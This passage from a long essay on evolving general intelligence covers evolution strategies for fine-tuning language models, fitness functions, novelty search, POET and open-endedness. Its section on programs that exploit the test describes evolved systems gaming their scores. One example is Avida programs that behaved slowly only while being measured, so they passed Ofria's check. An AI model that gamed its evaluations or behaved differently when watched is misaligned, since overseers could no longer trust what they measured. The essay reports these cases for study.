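This restriction can slow the search considerably. Someone who sees slightly more than a hundred labelled examples of a parity rule over 100 features can usually find the rule by solving a set of linear equations. An evolutionary process given the same examples uses them only to calculate average scores. Gradient descent has a similar weakness when it averages over many examples, so parity is not a general reason to prefer it to evolution.

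Feldman's result is also partly encouraging, because many known learning methods need only questions of the permitted type and so can be turned into evolutionary processes. But the mutations in his construction imitate the steps of a learning algorithm, so someone has to design them. And no one knows whether the behaviours that make up general intelligence form an evolvable class in Valiant's sense.

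### Peaks that are out of reach

Artem Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, showed that natural selection does not always reach a local peak (a genome that no single mutation can improve) fairly quickly, even when the fitness landscape never changes. Biologists have often assumed that it does.

A path through the space of 100-digit binary strings can have more than 10¹⁵ steps, each flipping one digit and raising the score slightly, with no shortcut available through a single flip. A population that climbs this path by single mutations never gets stuck, but it won't reach the top in any feasible time.

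Kaznatcheev proved that some landscapes with only one peak are hard in this way for populations that adopt one beneficial mutation at a time. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show that the landscapes of real organisms or neural networks are among them.

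An engineer may not need to reach the peak, because general machine intelligence requires only a good enough system. On a hard landscape, improvement continues indefinitely with smaller and smaller gains. Kaznatcheev compared this with long-running laboratory experiments in which the fitness of bacteria is still rising. Evolutionary engineers therefore cannot assume that a steadily improving search will soon reach the best design in its neighbourhood.

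### Estimating a slope from scores

When the score varies smoothly, gradient descent can calculate the slope with respect to every parameter. An evolution strategy estimates the same slope from scores alone.

Let θ be the vector of parameters and R(θ) its score. Each offspring has parameters θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the perturbation and ε is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The strategy adjusts θ to increase J(θ), the average score of all possible offspring.

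Moving θ changes the probability that an offspring lands on a particular point x, but does not change the score there. This probability density is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). Its slope with respect to θ is the density itself multiplied by (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The slope of the average score is therefore:

∇J(θ) = average of [R(θ + σε) × ε] / σ

The formula never uses the slope of R. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that it therefore works even when the score jumps abruptly, because averaging over the offspring smooths out the jumps. In practice, the algorithm creates n offspring, multiplies each perturbation by its score, and moves the parent in the direction of the average result. The parent moves towards perturbations that scored above average and away from the others.

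With few offspring the estimate is very noisy. Suppose that R is linear, so that its gradient g is the same everywhere, and choose units in which g has length 1. After subtracting the parent's own score, which does not change the average, the estimate is:

(1/n) × (u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + uₙεₙ)

Here uᵢ is the part of the perturbation εᵢ that lies along the gradient. In that direction, the estimate is the average of the squares uᵢ², which is about 1. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it is the average of n products of unrelated random numbers, which has mean 0 and variance 1/n. The squared length of all this sideways movement is therefore about d/n, and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is:

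1 / √(1 + d/n) = √(n/(n + d))

A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 a right angle. With 30 offspring and a billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00017 and the angle is 89.99 degrees. The sideways movement is nearly 6,000 times as long as the useful movement. Even a cosine of one half would require 333 million offspring.

Evolution strategies have succeeded in experiments with billions of parameters and about 30 offspring, even though this calculation seems to rule them out for large networks. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from the same geometry that an evolution strategy applied directly to a language model can hardly find directions of improvement, and it recommends reducing the number of dimensions first.

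### From video games to language models

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived the method in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good results, usually using gradient descent to make the rewarded actions more probable. The group's evolution strategy taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. After an hour of training, it did better than a standard reinforcement-learning method on 23 of 51 Atari video games and worse on the other 28. It needed three to ten times as much game experience, but it was easy to spread over many computers. Each computer can regenerate every perturbation from a shared random seed, so they need to exchange only scores.

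These networks had at most a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, give the population size as 10,000, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. Qiu and colleagues then applied an even simpler version, with a population of 30, to neural networks with up to 8 billion parameters that were trained on large amounts of text, known as large language models (LLMs).

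Gradient descent had already trained the models to predict text, a stage called pre-training. The evolution strategy only fine-tuned them, which means it trained them further on a particular task. In this task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers to make a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The group compared the results with those of two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has a model write several answers to the same question and uses gradient descent to make the better ones more probable.

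| Model | Correct before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
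| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods evaluated the same number of practice questions. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings for each model but used one fixed setting for the evolution strategy. The comparison was therefore not obviously biased in favour of the evolution strategy, though it covered only one kind of puzzle.

Other groups confirmed that the method works but did not find such a large lead. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) objected in *ESSAM* that Qiu's group had trained on only 200 examples, without the usual shuffling into small batches. They used the standard training and test questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The plain evolution strategy averaged 75.97%, below PPO at 77.72% and GRPO at 78.34%. Their modified version, which steers towards solutions that tolerate small changes to the parameters,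 reached 78.27%. A later paper from the same university, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), again found the plain version slightly behind on these problems, with 72.07% against GRPO's 73.26%.

An independent comparison by Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, was more favourable to the evolution strategy. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds with 30 offspring, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four tasks, by between 1.5 and 5.2 percentage points. Its lead on Countdown was 4.1 points, far less than the 28 that Qiu's group had reported for a model of similar size. Hoy and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task, so Sun's objection applies to their result too.

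These results suggest that the two approaches are about equally accurate in fine-tuning and that the evolution strategy needs much less memory. It used about a tenth as much memory as GRPO in measurements by Sun, Dang and colleagues, because it only runs the model and never calculates slopes.

The tie in the LLM results is less surprising given that reinforcement learning does not have the exact gradient here either. It receives one score for a whole answer and has to estimate which of hundreds of words contributed to that score. Qiu and colleagues suggested that randomness at every word hurts reinforcement learning, whereas an evolution strategy adds randomness only once, when it perturbs the parameters.

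### Making large populations affordable

Testing a large population of large networks is slow, mainly because each offspring needs its own set of parameters. Sarkar and colleagues sped this up with a method called EGGROLL. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million connections. EGGROLL draws one random number for each input and one for each output, 8,192 in all, rather than one for each connection. It then multiplies each input's number by each output's number to get the perturbation for the connection between them.

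Each perturbation is much simpler than a fully random one, but the sum of many is not. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, if the score is approximately linear, the shortcut makes the estimate only 0.098% more variable for a layer of this width. Sarkar and colleagues reported that the shortcut made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster at large population sizes.

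With the same hardware and running time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. This test gave EGGROLL an advantage because it used RWKV, a type of model that needs little memory while generating text. EGGROLL could therefore generate 1,024 answers at once on one chip, while GRPO had room for only 64. On the more common Transformer models, the two methods performed about equally.

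EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 13% to 30% on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, in 12 hours on 32 chips. GRPO needed too much memory to run in this setting, so there is no GRPO score to compare with.

### Why thirty offspring can be enough

The cosine between a step and the gradient is a poor guide to progress. When the score is linear, the expected gain depends only on the movement along the gradient, which has the same average length with thirty offspring as with thirty million. Movement at right angles to the gradient reduces the gain only when the landscape curves downwards in those directions.

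Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, put this into a formula. For a parent that moves with step size α after testing N offspring, the expected gain is approximately:

αρ‖g‖ − α² tr(Q) / 2N

Here ‖g‖ is the steepness of the gradient, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the offspring's scores reflect the gradient. tr(Q) is the downward curvature summed over every direction. The second term is the loss from moving sideways, and doubling the population halves it.

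With the best step size, the gain is Nρ²‖g‖²/2tr(Q). An exact gradient step can gain ‖g‖²/2λ, where λ is the curvature along the gradient. If k directions curve equally and the rest are flat, then tr(Q) = kλ. When N is well below k, the evolution strategy gains about N/k as much per step as the gradient does, even with perfectly informative scores. This ratio depends on the number of curved directions rather than the number of parameters. With 30 offspring, the evolution strategy would need about 33 million steps to match one gradient step if a billion directions curved, and ten steps if 300 did.

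Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and Countdown. For long stretches of training, all 30 offspring scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. In so many dimensions, random perturbations all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every offspring's score by about the same amount. The differences between their scores still show which directions are better, and taking a weighted average of the offspring cancels much of the noise.

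Two experiments support this explanation. Smaller perturbations produced offspring that did beat the parent, but training was slower because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between good and bad directions. Moving the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 offspring worked, but less well than averaging all of them.

In ordinary selection, the better offspring survive and reproduce. This procedure uses the offspring's scores to estimate a direction and then discards all the offspring, every one of which can be a failure. Its success is therefore evidence that slopes can be estimated from random trials, but it is little evidence about whether selection can improve things that have no useful average direction, such as program text.

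The offspring's scores must also differ. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, many perturbations leave the score unchanged. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest useful population. If both perturbations in a pair get the same score 90% of the time, 29 pairs give a 95% chance that at least one pair is informative. If they tie 99% of the time, it takes 299 pairs. When a model never gets an answer right, an evolution strategy has no partial success to select for, as with the all-or-nothing string.

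### What pre-training contributes

Qiu and colleagues suggested that such a small population might work because LLMs have low intrinsic dimensionality, meaning that only a few directions matter when fine-tuning them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) had already found evidence for this in pre-trained models. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they used gradient descent to adjust only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random rule spread over all the model's parameters. On one task, 200 numbers were enough for 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite later work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 parameters. They also argue that a broad region around pre-trained parameters contains many different improvements, so random perturbations have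 a good chance of pointing partly towards one.

Training from scratch is a useful test of this explanation because the network has no pre-trained structure to exploit. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model, with six layers of 256 units, from random parameters. The model used only 8-bit whole numbers, which ordinary gradient descent can't easily handle. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and the smallest performed far worse than the larger ones, even with the same text at each step.

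The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by gradient descent, but evolving it took about 180 times as many chip-hours. The comparison also favored evolution because the Transformer was trained with a basic form of gradient descent rather than the more effective versions that are standard for language models. Both errors are much higher than those of large language models, which get below 1 bit per byte.

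Thirty offspring were enough to fine-tune a pre-trained model with billions of parameters, while a far smaller model trained from scratch benefited from very large populations. This supports the view that pre-training is the main reason so few offspring were enough, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. Pre-training gives gradient descent an exact slope for every predicted character, so ignoring slopes puts evolution at a much greater disadvantage there than in fine-tuning.

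Small populations can sometimes work without pre-training. Dailey and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network of 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with only 16 offspring, and saw the same pattern of failing offspring and an improving parent. But recognising digits is an easy task, and the network was tiny by current standards.

The sideways movement also has a cost that scores on a single task do not reveal. Hoy and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model's parameters. If almost all the movement is random, the distance after T steps should be about:

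√(α²dT/N)

With their step size of 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 steps and 30 offspring, this comes to about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. Nearly all the change the evolution strategy made was therefore irrelevant to the task.

After training on the four tasks in succession, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also cite *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi and colleagues, 2026), which found that evolution strategies caused more forgetting than GRPO in two smaller models.

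This drift is a serious problem for reaching general intelligence in this way. A direction that has no effect on Countdown may matter for chemistry or conversation, and the more abilities a system has to keep, the fewer directions are likely to be harmless. Larger populations reduce the drift, but only slowly. By the same formula, keeping the movement as small as GRPO's over the first 100 steps would take about 225,000 offspring per step instead of 30.

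## What to select for, and in what environment

An evolutionary algorithm improves whatever its fitness function measures, so an engineer who wants general intelligence needs a score that rises with general intelligence. Nobody has such a score that takes little computation. As Shulman and Bostrom noted, testing candidates typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and each candidate's brain would probably have to develop, learn and think before its intelligence could be scored.

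Nature is a poor model for choosing what to select for, because natural selection never favoured intelligence alone. Cleverer animals may use more energy or take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from a better ability to learn. An engineer can remove these disadvantages, but then has to decide what to reward.

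### A formal measure

The most general answer comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and expresses this as a formula. The agent and its environment take turns, with the environment supplying an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing 1 wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same strategy wins only 18% of the time, while an agent that keeps count and switches to guessing 2 soon wins 81% of the time. The agent that keeps count is more intelligent in their sense because it does well with both pairs of coins.

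The formula adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

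The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to the most reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To know K, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter therefore presented Υ as a definition rather than a practical test. Any real test would have to use a finite sample of environments and approximate their weights.

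*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. First, K depends on which universal computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that changing the computer adds at most a constant to K, and that the constant is small for reasonable choices. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a difference of 20 bits can change it by a factor of a million. Second, simple environments dominate the score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance in them hardly affects its total score.

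This matters to an evolutionary engineer because the abilities that distinguish people from simple learning programs probably show mainly in complicated environments. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well. A population could therefore score much better on Υ without getting much closer to human-level intelligence.

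### A graded series of tests

A fitness function can be inexact as long as it gives credit for partial progress. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Legg saw promise in scoring candidates on a smooth landscape of pure intelligence tests in his 2008 doctoral thesis. They suggested that engineers could avoid some of evolution's dead ends by supplying tests that gradually get harder.

Smoothness matters for the same reason as in the digit-string example. As Legg said in an online discussion, even a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it.

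Some of the toy environments in *Universal Intelligence* show how such a series might begin.

| Environment | What earns a reward | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choice | Picking the action that usually pays more | A record of past rewards |
| Alternation | Picking a different action from last time | Memory of its previous action |
| Playground slide | Climbing, which pays nothing at first but more on the next turn than resting does | The ability to look two turns ahead |

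A program that can remember its last action earns more than one that can't, even if it can't plan yet, so selection can favour memory before planning evolves.

Continuing the series is much harder. Legg and Hutter wrote that for more complex agents, it is usually difficult to tell which of two is more intelligent. Sorting environments by complexity would not put the tests in order of difficulty either, because an extremely complicated environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They suggested that a problem is hard if its simplest good solution is complex. But engineers who knew the simplest good solutions to a long series of problems leading to general intelligence would have little need to evolve anything.

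### Circuits and programs that exploit the test

Legg and Hutter also warned against defining a quality by a fixed set of tests. They pointed out that, given any set of statistical tests for randomness, someone could construct a sequence that follows a regular pattern and still passes them all. Evolution can similarly produce candidates that pass the tests without having the quality, even if nobody intends it, because candidates reproduce according to their scores, regardless of how they got them.

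Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a famous example in 1996. He evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, working directly on a reconfigurable chip similar in principle to those in the CAM-Brain Machine. The circuit could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 4,096 cells, and it had no clock to measure time. A computer loaded each 1,800-bit genome onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and gave higher scores to circuits whose average output differed more between them. With 50 circuits per generation, the 5,000 generations needed at least two weeks of testing. By about generation 3,500, the best circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

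Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Most did not, but the circuit performed worse when he fixed certain cells that had no connected path to the output. These cells may have affected their neighbours through electromagnetic coupling or the chip's power supply, neither of which a designer would normally use to carry a signal.

The circuit also relied on conditions that had stayed the same throughout the tests. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but Thompson could not expect it to work beyond that. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7%, and the population needed about a hundred more generations to produce a perfect circuit there. A design fitted this closely to one chip may not work on another of the same model. Thompson and Paul Layzell later produced a much more robust circuit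 by testing each candidate on several chips under different conditions.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected many similar stories from researchers. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on speed over the ground. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. In another case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

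A third case shows that adding another test may not solve the problem. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population's copying rate kept rising anyway, because programs evolved that copied themselves quickly only when they received the main environment's inputs, which differed from the test environment's. After Ofria made the inputs alike, programs evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. The programs evaded the test without any intention of deceiving him, because it removed every fast copier except those that happened to be slow while he was measuring them.

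The researchers noticed these failures because anyone can recognise a sorted list or a creature that walks. An exploit would be harder to spot in a test of reasoning. If a computer generated thousands of puzzles, a candidate might score well by using some regularity in how the computer chose the answers. New puzzles from the same generator would have the same regularity, so only a different kind of test would expose the exploit. An engineer would need to keep inventing such tests as the population adapted to the old ones.

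### When a rising score leads away from the goal

A fitness function can also fail when nothing exploits it. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze and is scored on how close to the exit it finishes. If a dead end stops just short of the exit, robots that drive into it score well. The correct route may first lead away from the exit, so robots that have learned only its first half score worse than those stuck in the dead end. A fitness function like this is called deceptive.

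Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed ignoring the goal altogether. In their method, novelty search, a candidate reproduces if it behaves differently from earlier candidates. For the maze, they described a robot's behaviour by the place where it finished, and measured its novelty as the average distance to the 15 nearest finishing places of other robots:

novelty(x) = (1/15) × [d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, x₁₅)]

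The algorithm compares each robot with the current population and with an archive of earlier robots whose behaviour was novel at the time. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there no longer earns a high score, so selection favours robots that finish elsewhere.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks with NEAT to control the robots and allowed up to 250,000 tests per run. On a moderately deceptive maze, novelty search found the exit after about 18,000 tests on average, compared with about 56,000 for selection by distance. The difference was far greater on a harder maze.

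| Method of selection | Runs that solved the harder maze, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 3 |
| Random | 4 |
| Novelty | 39 |

Selecting for progress towards the exit was no better than selecting at random. The robots' networks and the mutations were the same in all three conditions, so the fitness function was responsible.

Lehman and Stanley argued that ambitious goals are especially likely to be deceptive, because the intermediate stages may not resemble the final result. This is a serious problem for a fitness function based on intelligence tests. A worm's nervous system was a necessary stage in the evolution of human brains, but every worm would have scored zero on a test of reasoning.

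However, novelty search succeeded in the maze partly because the researchers had chosen a good description of behaviour. They used the place where each robot finished, which has only two coordinates. If the robots can reach 20 distinguishable positions along each coordinate, there are only 400 places, and a search for new ones will soon include the exit. A description with 20 such coordinates would allow about 10²⁶ different behaviours, nearly all of them probably useless. Novelty search also did badly when the researchers opened the maze's outer wall, because robots could then keep finishing in new places outside. Later methods such as MAP-Elites combine variety with a measure of quality by dividing behaviours into categories and keeping the highest-scoring candidate in each, though an engineer still has to choose the categories.

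### Rewarding simpler abilities first

Another way to avoid deception is to reward abilities that might later become parts of the ability the engineer wants. The engineer then relies less on the fitness function and more on the environment, which can offer many different ways to succeed.

The clearest experiment used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes populations of 3,600 programs. Programs that performed any of nine logic functions on binary numbers received extra processor time, which let them copy themselves faster. The hardest function was EQU, which compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001.

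The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, and had to build every function from it. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, plus instructions that move the numbers into place. The reward doubled with each additional NAND operation a function required, so the simplest functions doubled a program's speed and EQU multiplied it by 32.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It did not evolve in any of another 50 populations, where it earned the same reward but the eight simpler functions earned nothing. This is the same contrast as with the digit strings, in a more realistic setting.

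No particular simpler function was essential. EQU could still evolve when the researchers withdrew the rewards for any one or two of them, and different populations reached it by different routes. The researchers traced one line of descent in which 111 steps led to the first program that performed EQU. Of these, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU appeared was one of the harmful ones, and EQU did not work without it.

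This is strong evidence that complex functions can evolve from simpler ones, which is what the researchers set out to test. It is less useful to someone trying to evolve intelligence. Logic functions can be ranked by difficulty by counting the NAND operations they require, and the researchers knew that EQU could be built from the same operations as the functions they rewarded. Nobody knows which simpler abilities to reward as steps toward language or scientific reasoning.

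Environments like Avida are almost nothing like the one in which human intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment designed to favour abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature, which also rewards fast instincts and sharp eyesight. A sceptic might insist that general intelligence can evolve only in a world much like our ancestors', which would take far more computation to simulate. No experiment has settled the issue, because no environment of either type has produced general intelligence. Thompson's circuit gives the sceptic some support because it depended on details of its surroundings that a simplified simulation would have left out, though this dependence also made the circuit less useful.

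### Environments that change with the agents

If nobody can write out the right series of tests in advance, an algorithm might generate it. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET (Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2019), evolves a set of environments alongside the agents that have to cope with them.

The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and the environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. POET begins with one walker on nearly flat ground and repeats three operations:

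- An evolution strategy improves each walker on its own course.
- When a walker does well enough, POET mutates its course to produce new ones, for example by widening the gaps. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers courses that differ from earlier ones.
- POET tries walkers on one another's courses. If a walker from elsewhere does better than the resident, a copy of it takes over.

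This judges difficulty by how well the current walkers perform, so nobody has to know a course's solution to decide when to introduce it.

The hardest courses that POET created and solved were too hard to learn directly. When the researchers trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same evolution strategy, the walkers typically learned to stop in front of an obstacle. Because of the penalty for falling, a walker that tries to jump and falls scores less than one that stands still, so this is another deceptive score. The researchers also tried starting on flat ground and gradually making the course more like the target. This solved some of the easier courses but none of the hardest.

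Moving walkers between courses explains part of the difference. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on one knee. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up to get over them. The upright walker then returned to flat ground and replaced the original because it was faster. With further training on flat ground alone, the original kept kneeling. Someone designing a series of lessons for walking on flat ground probably wouldn't include stumps.

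POET soon ran out of new courses to invent, because a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps, described each course completely. *Enhanced POET* (2020) generated the ground with small evolved networks, like those in HyperNEAT, which can produce a much greater variety of shapes. The number of new courses that the original version had both created and solved began to level off after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version's total was still rising at 60,000.

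The walkers on these courses still only walked. A more varied landscape allows more kinds of walking but does not reward arithmetic or conversation. *TerraLingua* (2026) also points out that POET keeps one fixed objective, completing the course. Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, has included generating environments automatically in a wider programme for producing general intelligence.

### Is open-ended search essential?

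POET is an attempt at open-ended search, which keeps producing new problems and solutions without a fixed final goal. The usual model is natural evolution, which had no target but kept producing new organisms, each of which changed the environment for the others.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, formally defined open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). A system is open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen everything the system produced up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of this prediction.

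- The output is novel if, however far ahead one looks, there is always something still harder to predict. For every T there is a later time T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- The output is learnable if seeing more of the history helps. For every t before T there is some later t′, still before T, with ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Television static meets neither condition. It never becomes harder to predict, and watching more of it doesn't help an observer predict it. A system that has settled into a repeating cycle isn't novel, because an observer who has seen the whole cycle can predict everything that follows.

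Hughes and colleagues argued that a superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended for human observers, meaning that it would do things people could not have predicted but could learn from studying. They gave the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow example, because it played moves that surprised expert players, who then learned from them. They also argued that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't remain novel forever to an observer who keeps learning about it, so training on more human text will not be enough.

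The argument is more convincing about what a superhuman intelligence would be like than about how to build one. Such an intelligence might well surprise people indefinitely, but that doesn't mean an open-ended search has to create it. AlphaGo's training pursued one fixed goal, winning at Go, and still met the definition of open-endedness. Someone could therefore accept everything Hughes and colleagues say about superhuman intelligence and still prefer gradient descent with a well-chosen objective.

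The definition also doesn't require the output to be useful. A machine that wrote an endless family history of imaginary kings, in which each generation married into families from earlier volumes, might satisfy it. Later volumes would become harder to predict for someone who had stopped reading, and reading more would help. Hughes and colleagues allowed for this by letting the observer and the error measure be chosen according to what people find interesting. But someone must then decide what is worth producing, which was the original difficulty.

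Finally, both conditions concern an unlimited future, but every experiment ends. A paper can report that new things were still appearing at the end of a run, as Enhanced POET does, but not that they would have kept appearing.

### Measuring novelty with language models

Some recent experiments use large neural networks to assess novelty or to suggest the next target. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, worked with Lenia, a simulated world in which smooth, lifelike patterns form and move. A person writes the first target, such as "a caterpillar". An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the simulation until its images match the words, as scored by CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. A second model, Gemma 3, is then given a video of the result and generates the next target. The group ran eight rounds from each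 of nine starting phrases.

They scored each image's novelty as 1 minus its greatest similarity to any earlier image in the same simulation, so 0 would mean an exact repeat. When the simulation had to match only the newest target, novelty rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first and last rounds. When it had to match the whole sequence of targets, the change was 0.002 ± 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average scores were only about 0.05, and even the increase in the first case was modest.

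The proposed targets could also become repetitive. In the version that kept the whole sequence, a run that began with "a flower" repeated the word "fragment" in its last four rounds. Baid and colleagues thought that showing Gemma the earlier targets probably biased it towards similar ones. Asking a model for new goals therefore does not guarantee that it will keep producing them, although a more capable model than Gemma, which had only 4 billion parameters, might do better.

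*TerraLingua* describes a much richer world. Twenty agents, each controlled by a language model, start on a 50 × 50 grid. They need food to survive, live for at most 100 steps, and can reproduce if they have enough energy. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read and edit. The artifacts included food maps, survival guides, rules for sharing energy, and rival political manifestos. The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

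A separate language model, which did not affect the simulation, rated the novelty of each new artifact from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all the earlier ones. The researchers averaged five ratings per artifact. The model also inferred which earlier artifacts had influenced each new one, so that the researchers could measure the longest chain of descent. They measured complexity by combining scores for each text's rare vocabulary, resistance to compression, unpredictability and depth of grammar.

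| Averages | Standard world | Artifacts invisible after creation | Plentiful food and longer memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before the run ended | 1,671 | 2,251 | 419 |
| Artifacts per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of artifacts with novelty above 4.2 | 0.21% | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| Longest chain of descent | 175 | 51 | 102 |
| Complexity score | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Most artifacts received a novelty score of zero. Greetings and food reports appeared early and soon became repetitive. The chains continued to grow longer as agents extended and combined earlier notes. Complexity kept rising or settled at a higher level in worlds where agents could reuse artifacts, and it stayed flat or levelled off quickly where they could not. Asking agents to be creative produced the most complex artifacts, with a score of 0.73, but those agents neglected to find food and their populations died out after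 108 steps on average.

*TerraLingua* concludes that novelty alone is a poor measure of open-endedness and that accumulation matters too. Its comparison supports this, because the longest chains of artifacts were more than three times as long when earlier work was readable as when it was invisible. But a long chain shows only that each artifact drew on an earlier one, and a note revised 175 times may be no more useful than the original.

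The ratings also need cautious interpretation. One artifact, which read "Hello, I'm alive!", received the maximum novelty score because it was among the first and there was little to compare it with. Even in the world where agents could not see existing artifacts, the longest chain of influence the model found in each run averaged 51 links. Ideas may have passed between agents through messages and memory, or the model may have inferred some influences that did not exist.

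The language model that controlled the agents stayed the same throughout each run. Offspring inherited slightly altered personality traits, such as openness and dominance, but no change that could make them better at reasoning than their parents.

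## Evolving a learner instead of a finished mind

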